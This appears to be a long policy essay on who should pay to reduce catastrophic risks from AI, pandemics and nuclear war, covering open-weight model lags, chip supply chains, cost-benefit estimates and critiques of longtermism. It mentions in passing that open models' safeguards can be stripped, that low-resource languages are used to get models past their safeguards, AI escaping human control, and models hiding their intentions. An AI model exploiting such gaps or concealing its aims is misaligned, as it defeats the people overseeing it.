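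Most countries mainly use AI built by foreign companies. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in one of those regions has almost no influence over how a leading model is trained, but its citizens would suffer if the model caused a catastrophe. It may also fear that safety requirements written abroad will delay its access to the technology. Blomquist and colleagues thought such governments couldn't be expected to drop this concern in return for a promise of future abundance. They called for these countries to get a say in safety rules, along with training and technical help.

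Even if only a few actors have the duty to act, many more countries can help decide what those few must do, much as residents have a say in the safety rules for a chemical plant they don't run. A difficulty with the view is that it makes it easy to conclude that only the responsible few need to take part in these decisions, and they would then be choosing how much risk everyone else must live with.

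### How long a lead in AI lasts

The main objection to this view is that control is less concentrated than it appears at any one time. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, alter them and remove their safeguards, and the developers can't recall them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. For each open model's score on an index of general capability, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

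Others have made similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's measurements since 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability.

| Source and date | What the estimate compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
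| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, all countries | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, American models only | 177 days |

The general lag shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so that gap may be narrowing. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, still judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These figures compare publicly available models. Raschka pointed out that companies may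 have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lead longer.

An open model can do damage even if it is half a year behind. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A criminal would not need permission from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to do the same.

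This objection is strong, but it doesn't make everyone equally responsible. The leading companies still reach each dangerous capability first, and they decide how much warning the rest of the world gets. Publishing a model's weights is also a single company's decision, so the firms behind the best open models are among those who control the hazard until they publish. But the lag limits how much any one company can achieve by holding back. On these figures, if the leader refused to release a dangerous model, the world would gain roughly three to seven months, or longer if the companies trailing it also refused.

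Hardware requirements slow the spread a little more. Kimi K3 is a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an account of a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla concluded that most people who hold the model can't run it. The best open model that fits on one such chip scored 23 points below the top of the index. Even Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match or beat the leading models of a year earlier, so hardware delays wide access by months rather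 than decades.

### Middle powers

Since large models need large numbers of chips, the countries that help make them also have some control. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells these machines, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive coating for the silicon.

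Several middle powers, countries with significant economies but far less power than the United States or China, could delay AI development elsewhere. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they are sold. A country that relies on the United States for its defence would find it far harder to withhold such equipment from American companies.

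Acting together would make such a threat more credible. If one country refused to sell memory to a chipmaker, the chipmaker could buy it from another, unless all the suppliers had agreed on the same conditions. The United States or China would also find it harder to punish five countries than one. The cost would still be considerable, since the members would lose sales and their customers would hurry to replace them, as China has been trying to do in lithography. A group of countries could start with a cheaper step, such as agreeing on one set of safety tests and closing their markets to models that fail. A developer could ignore one small country that did this, but would be more reluctant to lose Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union together.

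Blomquist and colleagues also saw a role for countries that develop advanced AI but take no part in great-power rivalry. These countries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", sharing advances that rivals might keep to themselves. They conceded that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another, which leaves this role to countries some way behind. Those countries can at least pool what they know. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Chile and the Philippines, nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, although the report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

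Countries without nuclear weapons also have some influence over those that have them. A few host other countries' weapons or train to use them, and they can refuse. But in recent years, some countries have instead sought more of these arrangements. SIPRI reported that in 2025 several European states, including Germany, indicated a desire for nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, in addition to the existing ones with the United States.

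In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, and the nuclear powers that joined agreed to move towards disarmament. In principle, this gives the states without weapons a bargaining position. They could threaten to leave the treaty, but building their own weapons would increase the risk they want to reduce. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference closed without a final document for the third time in a row. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Being in the majority has so far given middle powers little control over other states' arsenals.

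### Which hazards the view fits

The view fits nuclear war best, because nuclear weapons have few owners and everyone knows who they are. Warheads are hard to make and can't be copied like a computer file, and when a government takes its missiles off alert, outsiders can't put them back on. Other countries can press for restraint, but the owners make the decisions that would start or prevent a war.

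How well this view fits AI depends on where one expects the danger to come from. If the main threat is a frontier system escaping human control, a handful of companies and two governments largely determine the outcome, and a Portuguese AI safety plan matters mainly through the pressure it adds. If the threat is people misusing models that anyone can download, the leading companies have at most a head start, and every hospital and power company that someone might attack needs defences. Both dangers could be real, in which case the leading companies would have the heaviest duty, but others would have duties too.

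This view fits engineered pandemics poorly. Few laboratories have maximum containment, but much dangerous work doesn't need it, and the horsepox project showed how cheap such work can be. The places that matter for an outbreak's spread can also differ from the place where it begins. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a modelling study, found that the countries whose policies most affect others are those with the most travel connections and those with high-risk laboratories. The World Health Organization publishes guidance on laboratory safety, but no global body enforces it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA may be the closest thing in biology to a small group that controls the hazards.

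Responsibility based on control hardly applies to natural hazards. No government can start or stop a volcanic eruption, so a country that wants to be ready for one can't wait for whoever is responsible to act first. It needs another reason to prepare, and the most obvious is its own interest.

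## The view that each country's own interest is reason enough

A government could spend heavily on preventing catastrophe without feeling any duty to the rest of the world, because a disaster that ended humanity would kill its own citizens too. Many governments already have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving citizens' lives. People who hold this view argue that if governments applied that method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they would spend far more than they do now, even if they gave no weight to foreigners or future generations.

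### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the same hazard this year, so on average one will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $10 million to save one life. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects how much people will pay to reduce their own risk slightly, and it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

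American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often use surveys. Analysts who follow the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now use $14.2 million, compared with $9.1 million for 2012.

To value a measure against extinction, a government multiplies this figure by the number of its citizens and by the amount the measure lowers each citizen's chance of dying. This extends the method far beyond the risks that wage data cover. Those data show the extra pay roofers want for a slightly higher chance of falling, not what they would pay to avoid a danger that would also kill their children and everyone they know.

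### A calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied the method to the United States. They counted any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe, so their figures include disasters that humanity could survive. For the risk over the next 100 years they took Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

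1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent,

or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five people in every nine. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next ten years, which by their reckoning is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then put together a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on pandemics, including about $176 billion to continue a biodefence programme that the Biden administration had proposed and about $122 billion for a network that checks waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. They allowed up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI.

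The calculation depends on how much this spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defended the figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They called this a low bar, and it may well be, but it's a judgment they had no data to test.

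A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. They discounted the benefit by 7 per cent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted.

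### Jones's model of spending on AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached even larger figures for AI alone. He started from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He conceded that nobody had shown 4 per cent to be the right amount, so he built a model to estimate it.

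In the model, a society divides its income between consumption and safety for a period of several years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of living to enjoy the future. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thought 0.01 a plausible minimum. He put the risk at 1 per cent and the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, which is $10 million divided by about $56,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent and by 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

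This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness changes as spending rises. For the full model, Jones chose a baseline value for each uncertain quantity, then ran 10 million simulations that drew each quantity at random from a range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
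| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent. A smaller programme was best in only about 2 per cent, because spending usually either did enough good to justify a large effort or too little to justify any.

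None of these figures includes any benefit to future generations. The risk they assume is also lower than many specialists' estimates. Jones cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even the 1 per cent figure would be a huge increase in spending. It comes to more than $310 billion a year in the United States, as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety in 2026 are on track to pass $1 billion.

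Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, found the main conclusion hard to dispute but pointed out that Jones never specified who would do the spending. She suggested treating each national government as spending on behalf of its own citizens. This makes a great difference to most countries, as one can see from the condition under which the model recommends spending nothing. The first dollar is wasted if

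ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Now take a country with a tenth of the GDP. Its money removes roughly a tenth as much risk, so the left side falls to 0.3, and if it is acting alone it should spend nothing. If the model's economy is the American one, the cut-off is about a third of American GDP. At market exchange rates, China is the only other country above it.

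### A large country and a small one

Suppose a measure costs $20 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. A country of 340 million people who value a statistical life at $10 million would gain

340 million × $10 million × 1/10,000 = $340 billion.

A country of 5 million people who value it at $5 million, perhaps because they are poorer, would gain

5 million × $5 million × 1/10,000 = $2.5 billion.

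The large country would get back $17 for every dollar it spends, so it should buy the measure immediately, even if nobody else contributes. The small country would get back 12.5 cents per dollar, so it should not buy the measure alone. If the large country pays, both countries become safer by the same amount.

Mancur Olson (1965) called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from supplying the shared good even after paying the whole cost. The world is privileged in this sense because the large country would gain from funding this measure alone, as it would from deflecting an asteroid. Free riding does no harm here, because the large country would still pay if the small one refused.

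A privileged group can still end up with too little safety. If the next measure costs $400 billion for the same cut in risk, the large country will decline it, because it counts only its own benefit of $340 billion. Other countries would have to contribute at least $60 billion for it to agree. Shulman and Thornley gave a similar example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition that split the bill would gain more than it spent.

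The small country's own interest justifies only inexpensive measures. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million is worth $25 million to it, which would pay for inspectors to check that its DNA suppliers screen their orders, or for a few dozen specialists to test AI models. Nobody can measure whether such a step cuts the risk by that much. But some steps, such as supporting stricter laboratory standards at an international meeting, cost so little that they would be worth taking for a much smaller effect.

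It can also prepare for lesser disasters. Shulman and Thornley cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad come about once a century, so lowering the annual chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year to Americans. If the country of 5 million would lose half as much per person, equivalent protection is worth about $240 million a year to it. A small country can do little to lower the chance of a pandemic, but it can reduce its own losses with good hospitals and stocks of protective equipment. It keeps most of that benefit, so it has little reason to wait for others. These measures mostly protect it from catastrophes that humanity would survive.

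### How far the numbers can move

The table applies Shulman and Thornley's method to their $400 billion package with different assumptions, to show how much of this argument holds if the risk estimates are wrong.

| Cut in the risk this decade (percentage points) | Value of a statistical life | Yearly discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $7 million | 7% | $65 billion | $0.16 |
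| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.01 | $11.8 million | 3% | $161 billion | $0.40 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

Shulman and Thornley thought a cut of 0.5 points more realistic than 0.1, and at 0.5 the package is worth far more than it costs. But the benefit is proportional to the cut, and with their cautious values for the other quantities, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. If the true risk of catastrophe is a tenth of their estimate and the package removes the same fraction of it, a cut of 0.1 points becomes 0.01. The package then costs more than it is worth, even with the more generous value of life and discount rate.

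A government would also judge the measures one at a time. Money for AI safety might return far more than the average and the last few wastewater stations far less, so a package that is worth its cost overall can include measures that aren't. These doubts apply least to the measures against pandemics. They cost less than $32 billion a year and would pay for themselves if all they did was make another pandemic like COVID-19 a fifth less likely, so even a sceptic who rejects every estimate of extinction risk could support them.

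Jones's results are more robust in some respects. Halving the assumed risk to 0.5 per cent lowers the best level of spending from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP, and halving the value of life has the same effect. If a year's GDP would eliminate only 20 per cent of the removable risk instead of half, the best level is 7.2 per cent. But it falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline.

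So the case depends less on the exact chance of disaster than on whether money can reduce it. It is reasonably clear that money can do this for pandemics, where vaccines and better masks have obvious uses. It is much less clear for AI. Nobody knows what fraction of the danger a few hundred billion dollars of research would remove. Jones had no evidence from which to estimate it, so his simulations allowed for almost any answer.

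### Why governments still spend so little

On these figures, the United States would gain from this spending even if no other government paid anything. It is therefore odd that the country doesn't do it, and free riding can't be the whole explanation.

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh gave political reasons why governments neglect existential risks, which would apply even to a country with no neighbours. Preventing a disaster earns a government little credit, while responding to one gets media coverage. Voters have little reason to study these risks because one person's vote will hardly change them. Politicians who do understand the risks face pressure to deal with local problems that have visible solutions. Officials may also underestimate a danger that has no precedent.

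Leigh's best evidence is the record on pandemics. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all showed governments that a new disease could spread quickly. In early 2020, many rich countries still had too little protective equipment and testing capacity. Their governments had failed to protect their own citizens from a familiar kind of danger.

Spending on AI and extinction risks may be low because officials and voters don't believe the estimates. The pandemic record can't rule this out, because pandemics are far better documented than an AI catastrophe.

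Governments can also decline to use the method. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules while it considered other techniques. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency explained that the old comparisons had conveyed more certainty than they should. Researchers have studied the health effects of air pollution for decades, so a minister who wanted to ignore a calculation about human extinction could make the same complaint with much better grounds.

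### Leaving out future people

The argument so far gives no weight to future generations, who, according to Bostrom, would receive nearly all the benefit. When Jones added one future generation the size of the present population, the best level of spending in his baseline rose from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley replied that governments shouldn't base policy on the enormous value of future lives, because that would justify almost any sacrifice by the living. A government that did so might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from mildly risky technologies. Voters would remove that government, whereas a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis could last. They argued that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because most of the best measures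 for protecting future people also save the living cheaply. For exceptions such as refuges, which would save few people now, they wanted advocates to persuade citizens to pay voluntarily. If 340 million people were each willing to pay $10 a year, the government would have $3.4 billion a year for refuges.

This view is convincing for measures such as disease surveillance, but the interests of the living and the unborn don't always coincide. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1 per cent. A government concerned with its living citizens would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than would a government concerned mainly with extinction.

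The conflict is sharper with AI. In earlier work, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He found that if AI also helped them live longer, they should accept a fairly large risk. A 70-year-old hoping for a cure for cancer might reasonably want AI developers to hurry, while people born in the next century would gain much more from a delay that made them more likely to exist. The self-interest of living citizens is a good reason to pay for safety research, but a less reliable reason to slow AI development.

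Leaving out future people also avoids most of the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of estimates like Bostrom's. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad accepted the total view for the sake of argument, but argued that even on that view, people often exaggerate the value of reducing the risk.

One mistake is to assume that a cut in risk over all of future time is easy to achieve. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a reduction in risk of one-millionth of one percentage point and got 100 million lives. But the 10¹⁶ lives depend on humanity surviving for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity must keep the risk down to about two in a million per century. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 6. People today can reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over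 the risk a million years from now.

A related mistake is to ignore the other dangers that remain. In one model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a $250 billion biosecurity programme that makes biological extinction 1 per cent less likely costs $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated their estimate. If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction from all causes every century, most of those future years will never happen, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

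He also thought that people overestimate how many future lives there will be. Bostrom's figure assumes that the population holds steady, but birth rates are falling in most of the world. Thorstad cited a projection in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

All three corrections work mainly by reducing the number of future lives that a measure can be expected to save. Shulman and Thornley counted no future lives in reaching their $517 billion, and they considered only the risk over the coming decade. Background risk still matters slightly, because a person saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. But with a 20 per cent risk per century, someone with 40 years left to live loses only about 4 per cent of those years on average. A high level of risk makes saving humanity less valuable on Thorstad's calculation, because the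 future is likely to be short anyway, but it also exposes living citizens to more danger, which they have reason to pay to reduce. His criticism doesn't settle whether $400 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 points.

### Leaving out foreigners

A large country that protects itself from extinction also protects everyone else, but a government that ignores foreigners may put them at risk when its own country gains from doing so. Suppose a new AI model would bring the large country in the earlier example $1 trillion but add 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction. The added risk costs its own people $340 billion, so a government that counted only them would approve the model. If the other 7.9 billion people in the world value a statistical life at $1 million on average, the risk costs them another $790 billion. The total cost of $1.13 trillion exceeds the gain, so the world as a whole loses.

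The low value of $1 million also implies an uncomfortable judgment that deaths in poor countries are a smaller loss, because people there have less money and so will pay less to reduce their risks. Valuing everyone at $10 million would raise the cost to foreigners to $7.9 trillion.

Governments have sometimes counted harm to foreigners. The Biden administration included it in the social cost of carbon, its estimate of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, and Shulman and Thornley saw a case for doing the same with catastrophes. A government that ignored harm to foreigners could spend generously on its own citizens' safety and still approve the model, but counting that harm would mean no longer acting purely on its own country's interest.

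## The view that the public-good description is mistaken

Some critics think it is wrong, or at least misleading, to call existential risk reduction a global public good, though most people who argue about who should reduce the risk accept the description. The critics point out that people disagree about what needs protecting, that the owners of many safety tools can keep them private, and that much of the danger comes from people who profit by creating it. Few make all three arguments, and some of the best support for these objections comes from people who still use the term.

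### Whose future is at risk

Most definitions of existential risk refer to the value of the future, and people value different futures. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp based their criticism of the field on this point in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They compared Bostrom's definition with Ord's, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and with a third, the loss of much of the future's expected value. They argued that in all three the tragedy is the loss of what the future would have held, not the deaths of people now alive.

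They traced these definitions to an outlook they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (the belief that altering human biology could improve people's lives), total utilitarianism (the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, whoever has it) and strong longtermism (the belief that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future). They thought few people held all three views. In one survey they cited, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

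Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes includes a future in which humanity lives peacefully and fairly for the next billion years but never gets far beyond today's technology, as well as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Someone who cares more about equality than about technology might call the first future a success, and for that person a programme to prevent it would be a public bad.

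Ord tried to avoid taking sides by defining humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. He proposed that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on which future to choose. Cremer and Kemp considered this circular, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is.

The broad and narrow ideas are also easy to confuse. Journalists often report Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Leigh did the same in his Australian Treasury lecture, where he defined extinction as the complete loss of the species and then gave Ord's figure for it. The chance of extinction alone must be lower, but we can't work out how much lower from the total.

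### Response risk

Measures against a catastrophe can themselves be dangerous. Climate scientists call this response risk, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts it as a component of risk alongside the hazard and people's exposure and vulnerability to it. For example, governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming the particles had masked would arrive quickly.

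Cremer and Kemp worried most about political responses. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build a large system of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp thought this had made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cited a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for size and severity. The study is weak evidence about extinction, and governments may use emergency powers when a response is already failing.

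Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field was Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that someone may invent a technology that would by default destroy civilisation. He argued that if such a technology let a few individuals kill millions cheaply, stopping them might require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through wearable cameras and microphones that state employees monitor. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that some readers take this as a thought experiment. But Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and they feared that an aspiring autocrat could use it.

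Response risk is a reason to choose countermeasures carefully, but it is a poor reason to deny that safety is a public good. Testing wastewater for new pathogens carries little of this risk, while permanent worldwide surveillance carries a great deal. The broad definition of existential risk has an advantage here because it includes permanent tyranny, which Bostrom and Ord would both call an existential catastrophe. The narrow definition counts only extinction, so it would miss a tyranny that lasted forever but killed relatively few people.

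Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which societies are good. But they accepted that nobody can judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate without some debate about that question. They would put such choices to surveys and citizens' assemblies, though it isn't obvious who could convene an assembly for the whole world.

### Whose priorities

Other critics object to how much attention extinction gets compared with harms that poorer countries already face. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale cited autonomous weapons in Libya, call-centre workers in the Philippines who could lose their jobs to chatbots, and the electronic waste that rich countries send to poor ones. They claimed, without giving figures, that such risks are as large as the ones existential-risk researchers predict, but it is hard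 to see how lost jobs could be as great a harm as everyone's death. Their argument from Bostrom's own categories was better. If humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence by means that caused ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable countries, they argued, that should probably count as one of his flawed futures.

The economist Wim Naudé, writing in Daily Maverick's *Longtermism*, called longtermism a threat to Africa's development. He expected its supporters to divert money from aid and wanted to keep their thinking out of policymaking at the United Nations and the African Union. He also cited a 1995 growth model that linked concern about existential risk to a country's level of development, which would mean that mainly the rich worry about it.

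African governments' own documents give some support to the idea that their priorities differ. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development. Attention to safety was low in six of the thirteen countries and high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco. Governments that discussed safety mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

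Britain hosted the first global AI summit in 2023 to discuss safety, but Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, thought that this aim had faded over the later meetings. In *AI*, a commentator in The Navhind Times contrasted the American and Chinese race to build the most powerful systems with India's effort to use AI widely in its economy and public services.

Funding adds to the suspicion. In *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher estimated that Coefficient Giving, the region's main funder of AI safety, had given roughly $800,000 there, and wrote that local institutions were reasonably wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda".

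### What people agree on

The best reply is that nearly everyone wants the people now alive to survive. Cremer and Kemp conceded this and cited philosophers who think extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to future value. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, objects to the suffering and trauma extinction would cause, not to the billions of births it would prevent. Shulman and Thornley also counted only people now alive when they argued for spending $400 billion on prevention.

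Many people in the regions concerned want a larger part in this work. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) called the risks from the most advanced AI universal, though unequally distributed. They feared that a narrow focus on technical questions would leave out social and economic harms, but they still proposed an African AI safety institute. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) had made an earlier appeal in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Iluobe and Selvan argued that safety is not a luxury poor countries can put off, because some of the harms have already arrived and rules that others write now will be hard to change later.

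ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* recommends stricter regulation of high-containment laboratories and preparation for events that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. The Brazilian researcher gave an example of local and global interests coinciding. AI models' safeguards work less well in Portuguese, Spanish and indigenous languages, so people can use those languages to try to get a model to break its rules. Researchers who speak them are best placed to find the gaps, and everyone is safer once developers close them.

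People can agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about how much to spend preventing it. A health minister whose country loses thousands of children to malaria every year may want humanity to survive but spend the next million dollars on bed nets. Samuelson's theory of public goods allows for this, because it doesn't require a good to be worth the same to everyone. Ethiopia's different priorities are a reason to ask it to contribute less, but human survival remains a public good.

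### Public outcomes and private tools

The second objection is that researchers who produce AI safety work often have reasons not to share it, though one might expect them to share it freely if AI safety is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues described a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful.

If a company learns to trace why its model gives up halfway through long tasks, the same method might expose a model that hides its intentions, which would improve safety. It would also help the company fix the fault and sell a stronger product. A government that regards AI as a military asset won't want a rival to have this method. Some safety work also depends on capable models. Certain tests need an AI system that can reason well enough to judge another system's work, so only those with access to a strong model can run them.

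The problem doesn't affect all safety work equally, as their two lists show.

| Easier to separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Technical research on alignment |
| Testing protocols | Evaluations that need advanced AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising AI at scale |

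Blomquist and colleagues didn't distinguish consistently between safety research and capability research. They used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as their example of research that serves both purposes, but also listed interpretability tools among the work that can credibly be kept separate. Most research areas probably include both kinds of work. This overlap also gives companies an opportunity for "safety-washing", or presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as safety work, which makes it harder to tell who is contributing to the public good.

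This objection is right that the tools can be private goods, but the outcome can still be public. A dose of smallpox vaccine was a private good, because a clinic could withhold it and only one person could use it, but the eradication of smallpox was a public good. Similarly, an American company could make its models safer with a secret technique, and people in Peru would benefit without knowing the technique. Producing most public goods requires private goods, and Blomquist and colleagues also held that the core good stays public even when particular tools are private.

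The comparison with smallpox fails in one important respect. Giving a country the vaccine didn't help it make a deadlier virus, but sharing a safety technique that also improves capability could make one company's models safer while speeding up the development of everyone's. Keeping the technique secret, however, would leave rivals' models as dangerous as before. Blomquist and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries, or publishing the principles of a method while withholding sensitive details. Either might work for some techniques, but someone would have to decide which.

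### Seven candidates for the good in AI

People who call AI safety a global public good often have different goods in mind. Blomquist and colleagues list seven candidates, drawing on international statements and a December 2024 workshop. They found public features in all seven and didn't choose between them. The last column here applies the two usual tests, whether one person's use leaves as much for others and whether anyone can be shut out.

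| Candidate | What the world would have | Does it pass both tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | AI that people can control | The absence of disasters does, but a developer can keep its methods secret |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of AI's abilities and risks | Yes once someone publishes it, but the discoverer may not |
| Governance capability | Rules and institutions that work | Knowledge of good practice can, but trained officials are scarce |
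| Development infrastructure | Computing, tools and training for every country | No, because chips are scarce and owners can withhold them |
| Human agency | Real choice and control for people | Not always, because one country can protect it while another doesn't |
| Shared safety knowledge | A common store of research and methods | Yes if contributors keep it open |
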